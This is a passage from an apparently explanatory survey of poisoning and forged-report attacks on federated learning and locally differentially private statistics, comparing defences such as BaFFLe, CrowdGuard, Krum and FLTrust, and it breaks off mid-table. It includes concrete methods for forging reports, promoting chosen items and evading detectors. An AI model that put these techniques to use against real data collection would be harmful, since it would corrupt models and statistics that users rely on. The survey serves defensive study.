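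These shares are above the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for attackers who forge updates in a very large system, and forging scores requires similar control of the software. If all devices' scores had equal weight, an attacker with 0.01% of devices could reverse the choice between two models only if their accuracy differed by about 0.01 percentage points or less. Choosing the less accurate model would then hardly matter, unless it also had a flaw that the test doesn't measure, such as a backdoor.

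Researchers appear to have paid little attention to direct attacks on federated evaluation. Most work on poisoning concerns updates. The closest published attack, described below, makes a client's contribution to training look more valuable than it is. The shares given here come from arithmetic, and apparently no one has tested them in an experiment on a real system.

Apple's search for news settings might be easier to mislead than an average. Its formula favours groups of settings that lie close together and have low errors, and the server picks the group with the best result. An attacker might need only enough false reports to form one such group, for example by claiming almost no error for a set of nearly identical bad settings. The next iteration would then search only around those settings. Each iteration collected millions of results from thousands of devices, so a single device contributed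 many. Paulik and colleagues do not report testing this attack, and a live test would probably reveal clearly bad settings.

### Safer ways to compare models

The server could compare the median scores of A and B, since extreme values have little effect on a median. If honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 2% of devices report 0% for A and 100% for B, each median would move by about a quarter of a point and A would still win. The attacker would need about 4% of devices, instead of 1%, to make B win.

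But a median can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a new model is one point more accurate for 90% of users and 30 points less accurate for the other 10%, such as speakers of a particular dialect. The median change is +1, even though the average change is −2.1. The server also cannot calculate a median if secure aggregation gives it only the sum of the scores.

Giving every device the same weight removes the benefit of claiming extra examples. But a phone with five test examples then counts as much as one with 5,000, even though the smaller sample gives a much less reliable score. Paulik and colleagues note that individual results are very uncertain because many devices have little test data.

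Developers can avoid false reports altogether by testing the candidates on their own trusted data, much as FLTrust does with updates. Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning*, consider it often unrealistic to assume that the server has such data. Collecting it would also give up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect, and the data might not resemble what is on people's devices.

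Apple's speech recognition shows how the two can differ. Because devices had no correct transcripts, they estimated the share of misrecognised words from the software's confidence in each word. On a central collection of 3,654 requests, this estimate was 12.1%, close to the true figure of 12.0%. On 300,000 requests that stayed on devices, it was 13.1%. Paulik and colleagues traced the difference to recordings of only background noise, which had been removed from the central collection. An error of one percentage point could hide the gap between A and B, unless it affected both models equally.

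A live test of the chosen model offers some protection. It normally compares that model with the version already in use, so it can stop a bad model but won't show that a better candidate lost because of false scores. Apple also had people transcribe several thousand anonymised voice requests. This gave it a measure of accuracy that did not depend on the devices' scores, but it required people to listen to users' recordings.

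### Clients that vote on each new model

Some defences against poisoning also rely on clients to judge the model. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten randomly chosen clients check the shared model after each round. Each client measures the model's error rate on each class of the client's own data, and how these rates have changed since the previous version. It votes against the new model if the change is unusual compared with the changes between about 20 earlier versions. If enough clients vote against the new model, the server discards the update and goes back to the previous model.

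Clients can detect a backdoor this way without having the trigger, because inserting a backdoor often also changes the model's errors on ordinary inputs. In the experiments, one attacker used model replacement, and no voter had any backdoor examples. When rejecting a model took five votes, the clients caught every poisoned model. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of the clean models trained on CIFAR-10 and none of those trained on the handwritten characters of FEMNIST. When the server alone checked the CIFAR-10 models, using its own small test set, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of the clean ones.

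Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the check worked and made sure his model's errors looked normal on his own data. The defence still caught 95% to 100% of his attempts, probably because other clients' data differed from his.

A compromised device has less influence when the server counts votes on a model than when it averages the devices' reported results, because every vote counts equally. But if the server requires few votes to reject a model, a small group of compromised devices can block training by voting against clean models, and if it requires many, a small group can protect a poisoned model by voting for it.

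In the hardest cases, only about half of the voters recognised the poisoned model. Andreina and colleagues calculate that the defence would still tolerate three liars among ten voters, because about half of the seven honest voters, three or four, would object to a poisoned model. But if four votes are enough to reject a model, three liars can block a clean one when a single honest voter wrongly rejects it. The experiments did not include lying voters.

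Random selection makes such a group of compromised voters rare unless the attacker controls many clients. If 10% of all clients are compromised, four or more of the ten voters will be compromised in about 1.3% of rounds. If 0.1% are compromised, this will practically never happen.

The check also requires a lot of data. Each voter downloads about 20 earlier models of 10 megabytes each, or 200 megabytes in total, though Andreina and colleagues think compression could reduce this to 20 megabytes. They point out that a client chosen again soon needs only the models it has missed. But most phones take part only once in a task, so they would have to download the whole history.

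### Checks inside protected hardware

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) found in *CrowdGuard* that their version of BaFFLe failed against an attacker who used the constrain-and-scale method to make his update less conspicuous. The backdoor worked 80% of the time. Their model was at an earlier stage of training than the one in Andreina and colleagues' main tests, which may explain part of the difference in results.

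CrowdGuard is a defence in which clients examine one another's models before the server combines them. A backdoored model may give normal answers to ordinary inputs but process them differently from a clean model. Each client therefore runs its data through all the models and compares the outputs of every layer with those of its own model. It then votes on whether each model is clean. The models could reveal private information about other clients' data, so the check runs in a protected part of the processor that the computer's owner cannot read.

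The hardware keeps the models confidential and can prove that the approved program is running, but it can't prevent false votes, because a malicious client can give the program false test data. The server therefore divides the clients into two groups according to how they voted, ignores the smaller group, and adopts the most common set of votes in the larger one. A simple majority vote on each model would be fragile, because with 49 malicious clients among 100, a single mistake by an honest client could produce a tie.

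CrowdGuard correctly classified every model when 9 of 20 clients were malicious and when 49 of 100 were. It failed only in the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted all the poisoned models, but even then the attack did not implant the backdoor. These results depend on most clients being honest and come from tests on two datasets of small images.

Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for organisations. Checking 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds in a server's protected hardware, which is short compared with training. The number of models would be a much bigger problem on phones. Google's next-word model had 1.4 million parameters, or about 5.6 megabytes at four bytes each. If 5,000 phones took part in a round, every phone that checked all the models would have to download 28 gigabytes. Many phones have suitable hardware, but their makers restrict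 which programs can use it.

### Weighting models by their test scores

In *Federated Testing (FedTest)*, Ghaleb, Obeed and colleagues (2025) use clients' scores to decide how much each model counts. In each round, some clients test the others' models on their own data. The server combines the new scores with those from earlier rounds, giving recent ones more weight, and raises the result to the fourth power. A model scoring 80% therefore counts 16 times as much as one scoring 40%, instead of twice as much.

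In simulations, three or four of the 20 clients sent models with random parameters. FedTest gave better accuracy than federated averaging in both cases, and on CIFAR-10 it also learned about five times as fast. But random models are easy to detect because they perform no better than guessing. A model with a backdoor can score as well as one from an honest client, so it would keep its full weight.

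Ghaleb and colleagues say that false scores would have a negligible effect, because the server uses past results and relies on more than two or three clients. They report no experiment in which clients testing the model send false scores, and whether they are right depends on how many clients do so.

Suppose five clients test a good model with a true accuracy of 80% and a random one with 10%, and the server weights each model by the fourth power of its average score. If one tester reports 0% for the good model and 100% for the random one, the averages are 64% and 28%, and the random model counts only 4% as much as the good one. If two testers report these false scores, the averages are 48% and 46%, and the random model counts 84% as much. Including scores from earlier rounds would delay this effect but not prevent it if the same share of testers reported false scores every time.

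### Making a poor contribution look valuable

Some systems also use scores to choose or reward clients. Soltani and colleagues describe Oort, which preferentially selects clients when the model still makes large errors on their data, because it can learn the most from them. A compromised phone could report a large error so that the server picks it more often. The attacker would then supply a larger share of the updates without controlling any more devices.

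Organisations that train a model together may share the profits according to how much each has contributed. In *ACE*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) present what they call the first model-poisoning attack on the measurement of these contributions. A client with poor data sends a forged update that resembles what the whole group is likely to produce. It receives a larger reward at the others' expense, while the shared model remains about as accurate as before.

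The attacker predicts the group's next update from the previous ones. If $\Delta_{t-1}$ is the last change to the shared model, the prediction is

$$\hat\Delta_t=\Delta_{t-1}-H_t\,\Delta_{t-1},$$

where $H_t$ describes how the updates change as the model moves. The attacker estimates its effect from the last few models. Suppose the last two changes to a parameter were 1.0 and 0.8. The change shrank by 0.2 after a step of 1.0, so $H_t$ is 0.2 and the prediction is 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64. If the correction is longer than the last change to the model, the attacker treats the prediction as unreliable. He then trains honestly or sends the group's previous update again.

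Predicting an update took 0.004 seconds in one experiment, while training on the client's own data took 1.1 seconds. A client that predicts its updates can therefore collect a reward for very little computation.

Some servers measure a client's contribution by how closely its update matches the direction of the average update. An attacker can improve this score by enlarging their update. Suppose two clients send updates of equal length at right angles to each other. Each has a similarity of 0.71 with the average, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. If one client makes its update three times as long, its similarity rises to 0.95 and the other client's falls to 0.32. Limiting the length of updates would remove this advantage, but the predicted update could still score well at ordinary length.

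The attack worked against all five measurement methods that Xu and colleagues tested, and none of the six countermeasures they tried was adequate. Some of the methods use trusted test data on the server, which can show that a model is accurate but not whether the client trained it or copied what the group had already learned.

The experiments used ten clients over 60 rounds. The attacker needs several recent models to make his prediction, and a phone that takes part in only one round lacks them, unlike a hospital or bank that takes part in every round. The phone's owner also usually has no share of the profits to gain.

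## How do false reports distort statistics collected with privacy noise?

Devices also send companies statistics that can influence a model without training it directly. Apple, for example, chooses artificial emails based on which ones devices report as closest to their owners' mail. To hide each person's answer, a device can add random noise to its report before sending it, a method called local differential privacy. A single report then reveals little, but the server can still estimate the total because the noise largely cancels out over many devices.

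### Why a lie counts more than once

The simplest method, randomised response, dates from 1965. Suppose the server asks whether the owner uses a certain app. The device reports the true answer with probability $p$ and the opposite answer with probability $q = 1-p$. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ sets these probabilities:

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}, \qquad \frac{p}{q}=e^{\varepsilon}.$$

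A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, because the report depends less on the truth. At $\varepsilon = 1$, $p$ is about 0.73, so people who don't use the app still report "yes" 27% of the time.

If a share $f$ of people use the app, the expected share of "yes" reports is $s = fp + (1-f)q$. The server solves this for $f$:

$$\hat f=\frac{s-q}{p-q}.$$

If 10% use the app, about 31.5% of reports say "yes", and the formula turns this back into 10%.

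Dividing by $p-q$, which is 0.46 here, magnifies every report, including false ones. A device that skips the noise and always says "yes" adds as much to the estimate as

$$\frac{1-q}{p-q}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

people, or 1.58 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Suppose 5% of all reports come from such devices and 10% of the other people use the app. The estimate is then 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 158%, or 17.4%. If the same devices lied about the answer but still added the noise, the estimate would be only 14.5%.

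| Privacy parameter | Chance of a true report | People that one forged "yes" counts as | Estimate with 5% forged reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1.02 | 14.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.58 | 17.4% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.54 | 22.2% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 10.5 | 62.0% |

Stronger privacy weakens protection against false reports, as *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) explains. When honest reports depend only slightly on people's true data, even a large change in the data changes the reports only slightly. The server therefore has to treat small changes in the reports as signs of large changes in the data, and an attacker can cause small changes with few devices.

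The server cannot identify the forged reports, because many honest people who don't use the app also report "yes". Adding honest devices doesn't reduce the distortion if the attacker's share stays the same. With a million reports at $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise typically moves the estimate by about 0.1 percentage points, while forged reports making up 5% of the total move it by 7.4 percentage points.

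Much smaller shares of compromised devices do little harm to a yes-or-no statistic. If 0.1% of devices always report "yes", the estimate rises by 0.15 percentage points. To skip the noise, an attacker must control a device's software, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for only 0.01% of devices in a very large system. That share would move the estimate by 0.015 percentage points.

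### Promoting chosen items

An attacker has more ways to distort the results when a question has many possible answers. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) studied an attacker who wants certain items to look popular. For example, he might make a phishing site look like a common home page in Chrome, where Google has used local differential privacy to collect people's home pages. He adds fake users, the equivalent of fake clients in federated learning, and forges their reports.

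In OUE, one of the attacked methods, each device prepares a list with a 1 for the user's item and a 0 for every other item. The device then keeps the 1 with probability one half and changes each 0 to 1 with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, or 27% at $\varepsilon = 1$. An honest report about 102 items therefore contains about 28 ones.

Because honest reports contain many ones, a fake user can mark all of the attacker's items at once, then add ones at random elsewhere until the total number of ones looks normal. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a fake user who promotes ten items adds 3.16 people to the estimated count for each item.

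Cao and colleagues tested the attack on artificial data, San Francisco fire department records and US census data. The census data covered 389,894 people in 102 cities. With 5% fake users and $\varepsilon = 1$, the estimated shares of ten randomly chosen cities rose by a combined 158 percentage points under OUE. These ten cities then appeared to hold more than 100% of the people, and the estimates for the other cities added up to less than zero.

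The attack did even more damage under kRR, in which each device reports a single item, usually not the true one. With 102 cities, a device reports its own city only 2.6% of the time, so the server magnifies each report about 60 times. But at $\varepsilon = 1$, kRR is the most accurate of the three tested methods only when the list has ten items or fewer, so a careful designer would not choose it here.

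The attack also worked against a method that only identifies the most common items. With 5% fake users, ten unpopular items all reached the top 15. When fake users lied about their item but added the noise correctly, none of the ten reached the top 20, even with 10% fake users. Forcing devices to add the noise would have stopped this attack.

Cao and colleagues argue that fake users are cheap, citing prices of 3 to 50 cents for a phone-verified Google account. The roughly 20,500 accounts needed in the census experiment would cost about $600 to $10,000. However, an account alone would not be enough if the server required attestation from the device.

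### Where the countermeasures fail

A simple countermeasure is normalisation, in which the server subtracts the lowest estimate from all the others, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. The server can also look for fake users by searching for sets of items that appear together in unusually many reports. Under OUE, an honest user who has none of the attacker's ten items marks all ten only about twice in a million reports, so it would stand out if 5% of reports did.

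The table shows the ten cities' combined gain in percentage points when 5% of users are fake. In OLH, the third method, each device chooses a random rule that sorts the items into a few groups, four here. The device reports the rule and, with noise, the group that contains its item.

| Method | No countermeasure | Normalisation | Removing detected users | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kRR | 272 | 43 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
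| OUE | 158 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| OLH | 118 | 43 | 118 | 43 |

Detection failed under OLH because each fake user promotes a different subset of the target items, so no large set recurs often enough to be detected. For each fake user, the attacker tries 1,000 rules and keeps the one that puts the most targets into the same group, but with ten targets he finds no rule that groups them all. Under OUE, an attacker can deliberately give each fake user a random subset of the targets, which reduces his gain but evades detection.

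Searching for sets also fails when the attacker promotes only one or two items, since honest reports often contain the same pair. For a single target, Cao and colleagues propose a different test. Fake users always mark the target but mark other items at random, so knowing that a report contains the target helps unusually little in predicting its other items. The test became more reliable as the share of fake users grew, and it was less reliable under OLH than under OUE.

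Under OUE, the search for sets also failed when fake users made up 0.1% or less of the total. At 0.1%, each promoted item gains about 0.3 percentage points, which is no more than the usual random error in a survey the size of the census dataset. But with 100 million reports, the random error is only about 0.02 points, and an extra 0.3 points could make an obscure word or website look popular.

*Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects fake users by counting the 1s in each report. In Cao and colleagues' attack, every fake report contains the average number of 1s expected in an honest report, whereas the number in honest reports varies. In the census example, every fake report would contain exactly 27, compared with about 9% of honest reports. The server looks for an excess of reports with the same count and removes the group of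 users whose absence brings the remaining reports closest to the expected pattern. In most cases, the method scored about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed fake users and false accusations lower the score. The earlier method scored about 0.3.

An attacker can evade this too by varying the number of ones as honest users do. Li and colleagues therefore add a test that checks the totals rather than individual users. The server adds up the estimated counts of all items that are too common to be explained by noise. If the sum is larger than the number of users, someone has probably inflated some counts. This test was 100% accurate in almost all the settings they tried, but they expect it to work less well when there are few fake users or the noise is weak.

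The test also doesn't show which reports are false, so the server has to collect the data again or repair the estimates. The most useful repair was to require that no estimate be negative and that all of them add up to 100%. Under this rule, an attacker can still raise the estimates for some items, which lowers the estimates for others.

Other researchers have extended the attacks to other kinds of statistics. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) covers rankings, and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) covers the number of groups of three people in a network who are all connected to one another.

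### How much distortion is unavoidable?

Cheu and colleagues asked how well any method could resist an attacker who wants the statistics to be as wrong as possible. They considered methods in which each device reports once, without a back-and-forth with the server. Let $n$ be the number of users and $m$ the number the attacker controls. For a yes-or-no question, they proved that every such method can have an error of about

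$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{m}{n}\right),$$

leaving out constant factors. The first term comes from the noise and shrinks as more people take part, but the second depends only on the attacker's share and $\varepsilon$. The proof shows that the server cannot reliably tell manipulated reports from honest reports by a population with a different true share. No cleverer formula can therefore remove the error.

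If there are $d$ possible answers, the attacker can distort the estimated shares by a total of about

$$\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

again without constant and logarithmic factors. Lying about the data while adding the noise correctly would distort them by only about $m/n$. Take a keyboard that counts which of 10,000 words people type, with $\varepsilon = 1$. The attacker's influence is then about 100 times as large as his share of users, so roughly 1% of users could make the statistics worthless.

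With $n$ users and $d$ possible words, an attacker needs about $\sqrt{nd}$ devices to do as much damage as the privacy noise itself. For a billion users and 10,000 words, that is about 3 million devices, or 0.3% of the total, which is about 30 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for forged updates.

Methods that are equally accurate with honest users can differ greatly in how well they resist false reports. If each device sends a separate noisy answer for each of $d$ items, the attacker's influence is about $\sqrt d$ times larger than necessary, or 100 times for the 10,000 words. Better methods limit each device to a single yes-or-no reply. In one of them, the server gives each device a random list that assigns +1 or −1 to every item, and the device reports its own item's sign with noise. The server multiplies each reply by that device's list and averages the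 results.

Fake users distort the statistics more if they can choose their own lists, because they can put +1 next to all ten of the attacker's items. At $\varepsilon = 1$, 5% of users would then raise the items' combined share by about 108 percentage points. If the server chooses the lists, about half of the ten items have the wrong sign on a typical list, and the same users raise the share by only about 27 points. Li and colleagues likewise note that server-chosen lists or sorting rules greatly restrict the attacker.

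Cheu and colleagues recommend ensuring that devices add the noise correctly, for example through attestation, or using cryptography to reduce the noise needed. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) proposes a system with trusted processors in which fake users can lie about their data but cannot forge the noisy result.

### Popularity and ratings together

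An app store might want to know how many people use an app and how highly they rate it. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Key-Value Data* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows that fake users can raise both figures at once by reporting that they use an attacker's chosen apps and giving those apps the highest rating.

Stronger privacy does not always help the attacker. In PrivKVM, one of the three methods attacked, each device reports on only one randomly chosen app. With one target app, the attacker's gain in popularity grows as privacy gets stronger. With two targets it stays the same, and with more than two it shrinks.

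This follows from the arithmetic of randomised response. If the part of $\varepsilon$ that protects app use is 1, a forged report adds 1.58 people to one target but subtracts 0.58 from each of the others, because the server treats it as a "no" for them. The net gain across two targets is one person, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, but across three it is only 0.42 in this example.

PrivKVM collects data in several rounds, so the server can also look for fake users by comparing each user's reports across rounds. Fake users tend to send similar reports every time, while honest users' reports vary because of the noise. Wu and colleagues found that this check made the attacker's gains negligible when there were few fake users and few targets, but not when either number was large.

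### Training a model with noisy updates

Clients in federated learning can also add noise to their updates before sending them. Cheu and colleagues' theory covers this case if the updates have limited length. The attacker's influence on the average again grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but with a well-designed method it hardly depends on the number of parameters. If the server instead adds the noise after combining the updates, it doesn't have to magnify individual updates.

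Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, trained image classifiers with 20 clients, two of them compromised. The compromised clients trained in reverse to increase the model's errors, then added the required noise in some attacks and skipped it in others. The strongest attack used a form of model replacement to install a chosen bad model.

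The table shows the percentage of images misclassified when clients limited the length of each training example's contribution and added noise during training. The server took a plain average.

| Images | No attack | Random updates | Reversed training, with noise | Chosen bad model, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 5.2 | 30.9 | 84.7 | 88.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 22.4 | 40.0 | 55.9 | 90.0 |
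| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 36.8 | 54.0 | 60.6 | 90.0 |

The strongest attack reduced the models' accuracy to chance or close to it. But the noise may not have caused this, since an attacker can easily ruin a plain average without noise too. The privacy protection was also weak, with $\varepsilon$ at 13 for the digits and 85 for the photos.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate experiment on the digits, in which they varied the noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, attacks were highly effective with only 5% to 10% of clients, even when the server used Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Less noise made the model more resistant. Noise spreads out the honest updates, which probably makes forged ones harder to recognise.

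Multi-Krum rejected most of the simpler attacks. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that keeps forged updates close to the centre of the honest ones. With 15% of clients compromised, it raised the error rate above 60% for two of the three training methods. The third method, which replaces every parameter with one of two permitted values, resisted the attack on the digit and clothing data until 20% to 25% of clients were compromised. The attacker had the unusual advantage of being able to read all the honest clients' noisy updates before sending his own.

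A failed training run is also harder to repeat when clients add noise. Each client has a privacy budget, the total privacy loss it will accept, and every round uses up part of it. If the budgets run out before the model converges, the server cannot simply ask the same clients to start again. The two compromised clients here supplied a tenth of the updates in every round. An attacker could hardly do that on phones, so such a failure is much less likely there.

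## Which ways of combining updates limit the damage?

If a server takes a plain average of the updates, the model learns from every client, but a single client can set the result to any value. Ignoring every update would prevent poisoning, but the model would never learn anything, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Other aggregation rules lie between these extremes. They limit what a forged update can do, but most also lose some of what honest clients have learned.

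### One example under four rules

Suppose five phones train a model with one parameter. Four honest phones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker sends −20. The plain average is −3.2, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the other three, which gives about 0.97. Norm bounding with a limit of 1.5 shortens −20 to −1.5, and the average becomes 0.5, so the parameter moves the right way but more slowly.

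The value −20 is an easy case because it is far from the others. The attacker could instead send 0.9, which an honest phone might well have sent. Or the fifth phone could belong to an honest person with unusual habits and send 3.

| Rule | Forged −20 | Forged 0.9 | Honest 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.2 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
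| Average with a limit of 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.1 |

No rule can recognise the forged 0.9, but it does little harm here because the honest phones' values are so close together that a forged value within their range can barely shift the result. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which the honest clients disagree. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which came from an honest client but moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the honest average.

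These methods also suppress honest but unusual updates, such as the fifth phone's honest 3. The median is 1.0 whatever that phone sends, so it excludes the unusual user as completely as the attacker. The trimmed mean lets through very little of the user's contribution. Norm bounding keeps a quarter of it, because including the fifth phone raises the average from 1.0 to 1.1, compared with 1.4 without the bound.

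### The median and the trimmed mean

In a real model, the server applies these two rules to each parameter separately. Let $x_k^i$ be the value that client $i$ sends for parameter $k$, and let $K$ be the number of clients. The median rule sets

$$g_k=\operatorname{median}\{x_k^1,\dots,x_k^K\},$$

and the trimmed mean sets

$$g_k=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)K}\sum_{x\in U_k}x ,$$

where $U_k$ contains the values left after the server removes the largest and the smallest share $\beta$.

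The median works only if attackers make up less than half of the clients. To use the trimmed mean, the server also needs a good estimate of the attackers' share, because $\beta$, the fraction of values removed at each end, has to be at least that large. If the server removes 5% at each end and 8% of clients send huge values, some of the forged values stay in the average.

Yin and colleagues calculated how much error remains. Suppose each of $K$ clients has $N$ examples, all drawn from the same source, and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. For learning problems with a single, clearly defined best solution, they proved that no rule can guarantee an error smaller than about

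$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right),$$

leaving out constants. The term $\alpha$ comes from the attackers, and $1/\sqrt K$ is the ordinary error from having a limited number of clients. With 5,000 clients, the ordinary term is about 0.014. An attacker with 0.1% of them adds only 0.001.

The trimmed mean reaches this limit. The median reaches it only if each client has roughly as many examples as there are clients, and with 5,000 clients, few phones will hold that many. Phones also don't draw their data from the same source, and neural networks rarely have a single best solution, so the result is at most a rough guide for a keyboard.

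The formula also leaves out the number of parameters. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of that number unless the honest updates meet fairly strict conditions. For a next-word model with 1.4 million parameters, the square root is about 1,200, so a small shift in every parameter can add up to a large change in the model. More complex rules avoid this growth.

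### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), who proposed it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, first considered a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers working together can defeat that rule. Suppose three honest phones send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. One attacker sends −20, and the other sends −4.25, which is the average of all five values. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks −4.25.

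Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates. If the server expects $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, it gives each update the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in \mathcal N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to update $i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. In the example with −20 and one expected attacker, only the two nearest neighbours count. Each update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the forged one scores about 878, so Krum picks 1.0.

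The rule requires $n>2f+2$, so attackers can make up at most slightly less than half of the clients. The server also has to know $f$. The experiments in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) gave Krum the true number of malicious clients each time, but an operator would have to guess it.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if honest updates follow the same distribution and lie close together. For 50 clients with 5 attackers, their formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than 8% of the gradient's length. This distance is probably much larger when data is uneven across phones. The condition also becomes harder to meet late in training, because the true gradient shrinks while the differences between users remain.

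*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a guarantee for a slightly changed version of Krum that holds for any share of attackers below half. With 10% attackers, the chosen update lies at most about 2.6 times as far from the honest average as honest updates typically do. This limit keeps the error small when honest updates are similar, but it allows a large error when users differ greatly.

Multi-Krum discards fewer honest updates than Krum. It picks an update with Krum, sets it aside, repeats this with the remaining updates, and then averages the ones it picked. As Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, the number of picks $c$ must satisfy $n-c>2f+2$. With $n=50$ clients and $f=5$ attackers, the server can average up to 37 updates.

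Bulyan combines both approaches by selecting a set of updates with Krum and then, for each parameter, averaging the selected values closest to the median. It requires $n\ge 4f+3$, so attackers must make up less than a quarter of the clients, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*.

All three rules compare every pair of updates. A round with 5,000 phones requires about 12.5 million comparisons of complete updates, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider too much computation for production systems.

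### Norm bounding and added noise

Norm bounding doesn't try to identify attackers. It shortens every update longer than a limit $L$ and then takes the average:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{L}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right).$$

The server doesn't need to estimate how many attackers there are. Attackers who send a share $\alpha$ of the updates can shift the average by at most $\alpha L$ in one round. The rule doesn't suddenly break down at any particular share, but attackers who send more than half of the updates can outweigh everyone else.

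Norm bounding applies its limit to each round separately, so an attacker who always pushes in the same direction can still make progress. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients forging updates. Accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points under norm bounding and did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In their main experiments, with up to 1% of clients compromised, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point in most cases under any of these three rules.

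The same experiments showed that theoretical guarantees predict performance poorly. In theory, the trimmed mean withstands up to 25% attackers. But with 10% attackers on a handwritten-character task, it lost more accuracy than norm bounding, which had no established guarantee.

The server also has to choose the limit on update length. A high limit lets attackers send larger updates, while a low one also shortens honest updates and slows learning. FLAME, a defence against backdoors, sets the limit in each round to the median length of the updates, which attackers cannot change much as long as they are a minority.

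Some defences also add random noise after shortening the updates:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{L}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right)+z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise blurs the small parameter changes a backdoor may depend on, but it also blurs what honest clients have taught the model, so $\sigma$ has to be small. FLAME needs less noise because it discards suspicious updates first.

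CRFL limits the length of the whole model and adds noise to it in every round. When the finished model classifies an input, CRFL makes many noisy copies of the model and takes their most common answer. If an attacker has moved the model only a short distance and the copies agree clearly enough, that answer is provably the same as it would have been without the attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues list both CRFL and FLAME as requiring an honest majority.

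### Comparison with the server's own update

FLTrust needs trusted data instead of a limit on the attackers' share. The server collects a small, clean dataset and in each round trains on it to produce its own update, $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score based on the angle between the client's update and its own:

$$T_k=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)\bigr).$$

An update in the same direction scores 1, one at an angle of 60 degrees scores 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more scores 0. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own, and the result is

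$$\frac{1}{\sum_k T_k}\sum_k T_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k .$$

If the server's update in the five-phone example is 1.0, the forged −20 scores 0. The others all become 1.0, so the result is also 1.0. An honest 3 would also become 1.0, so it would lose its extra strength but still count.

Because the reference comes from the server, FLTrust can in principle work even when most clients are malicious. But the trusted data must resemble the users' data. If the trusted data contain only English text, an honest update from someone who types in Finnish might be almost at a right angle to the server's and receive almost no weight. The server would also have to compute a new reference update every round, though training on a small dataset takes little of a data centre's computing power.

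### What the rules cost and what they stop

A defence runs in every round, including the many without an attacker, so any harm it does to normal training matters. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules for combining updates in 2021 by training with no attack on the CIFAR-10 photos, spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a small image classifier of that time.

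Zhang, Liu and colleagues benchmarked 17 defences against 15 attacks on two image collections, with even and uneven data and two ways of training, a total of 2,040 combinations. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for uneven data when clients train for several passes before sending an update, as in ordinary federated averaging. The third column shows the average accuracy under eight attacks that forge updates. The last column shows how often the attacker's chosen error appeared, averaged over seven attacks, most of them backdoors. All figures are percentages.

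| Rule | Accuracy without attack (2021) | Accuracy under forged updates (2025) | Attacker's chosen error (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
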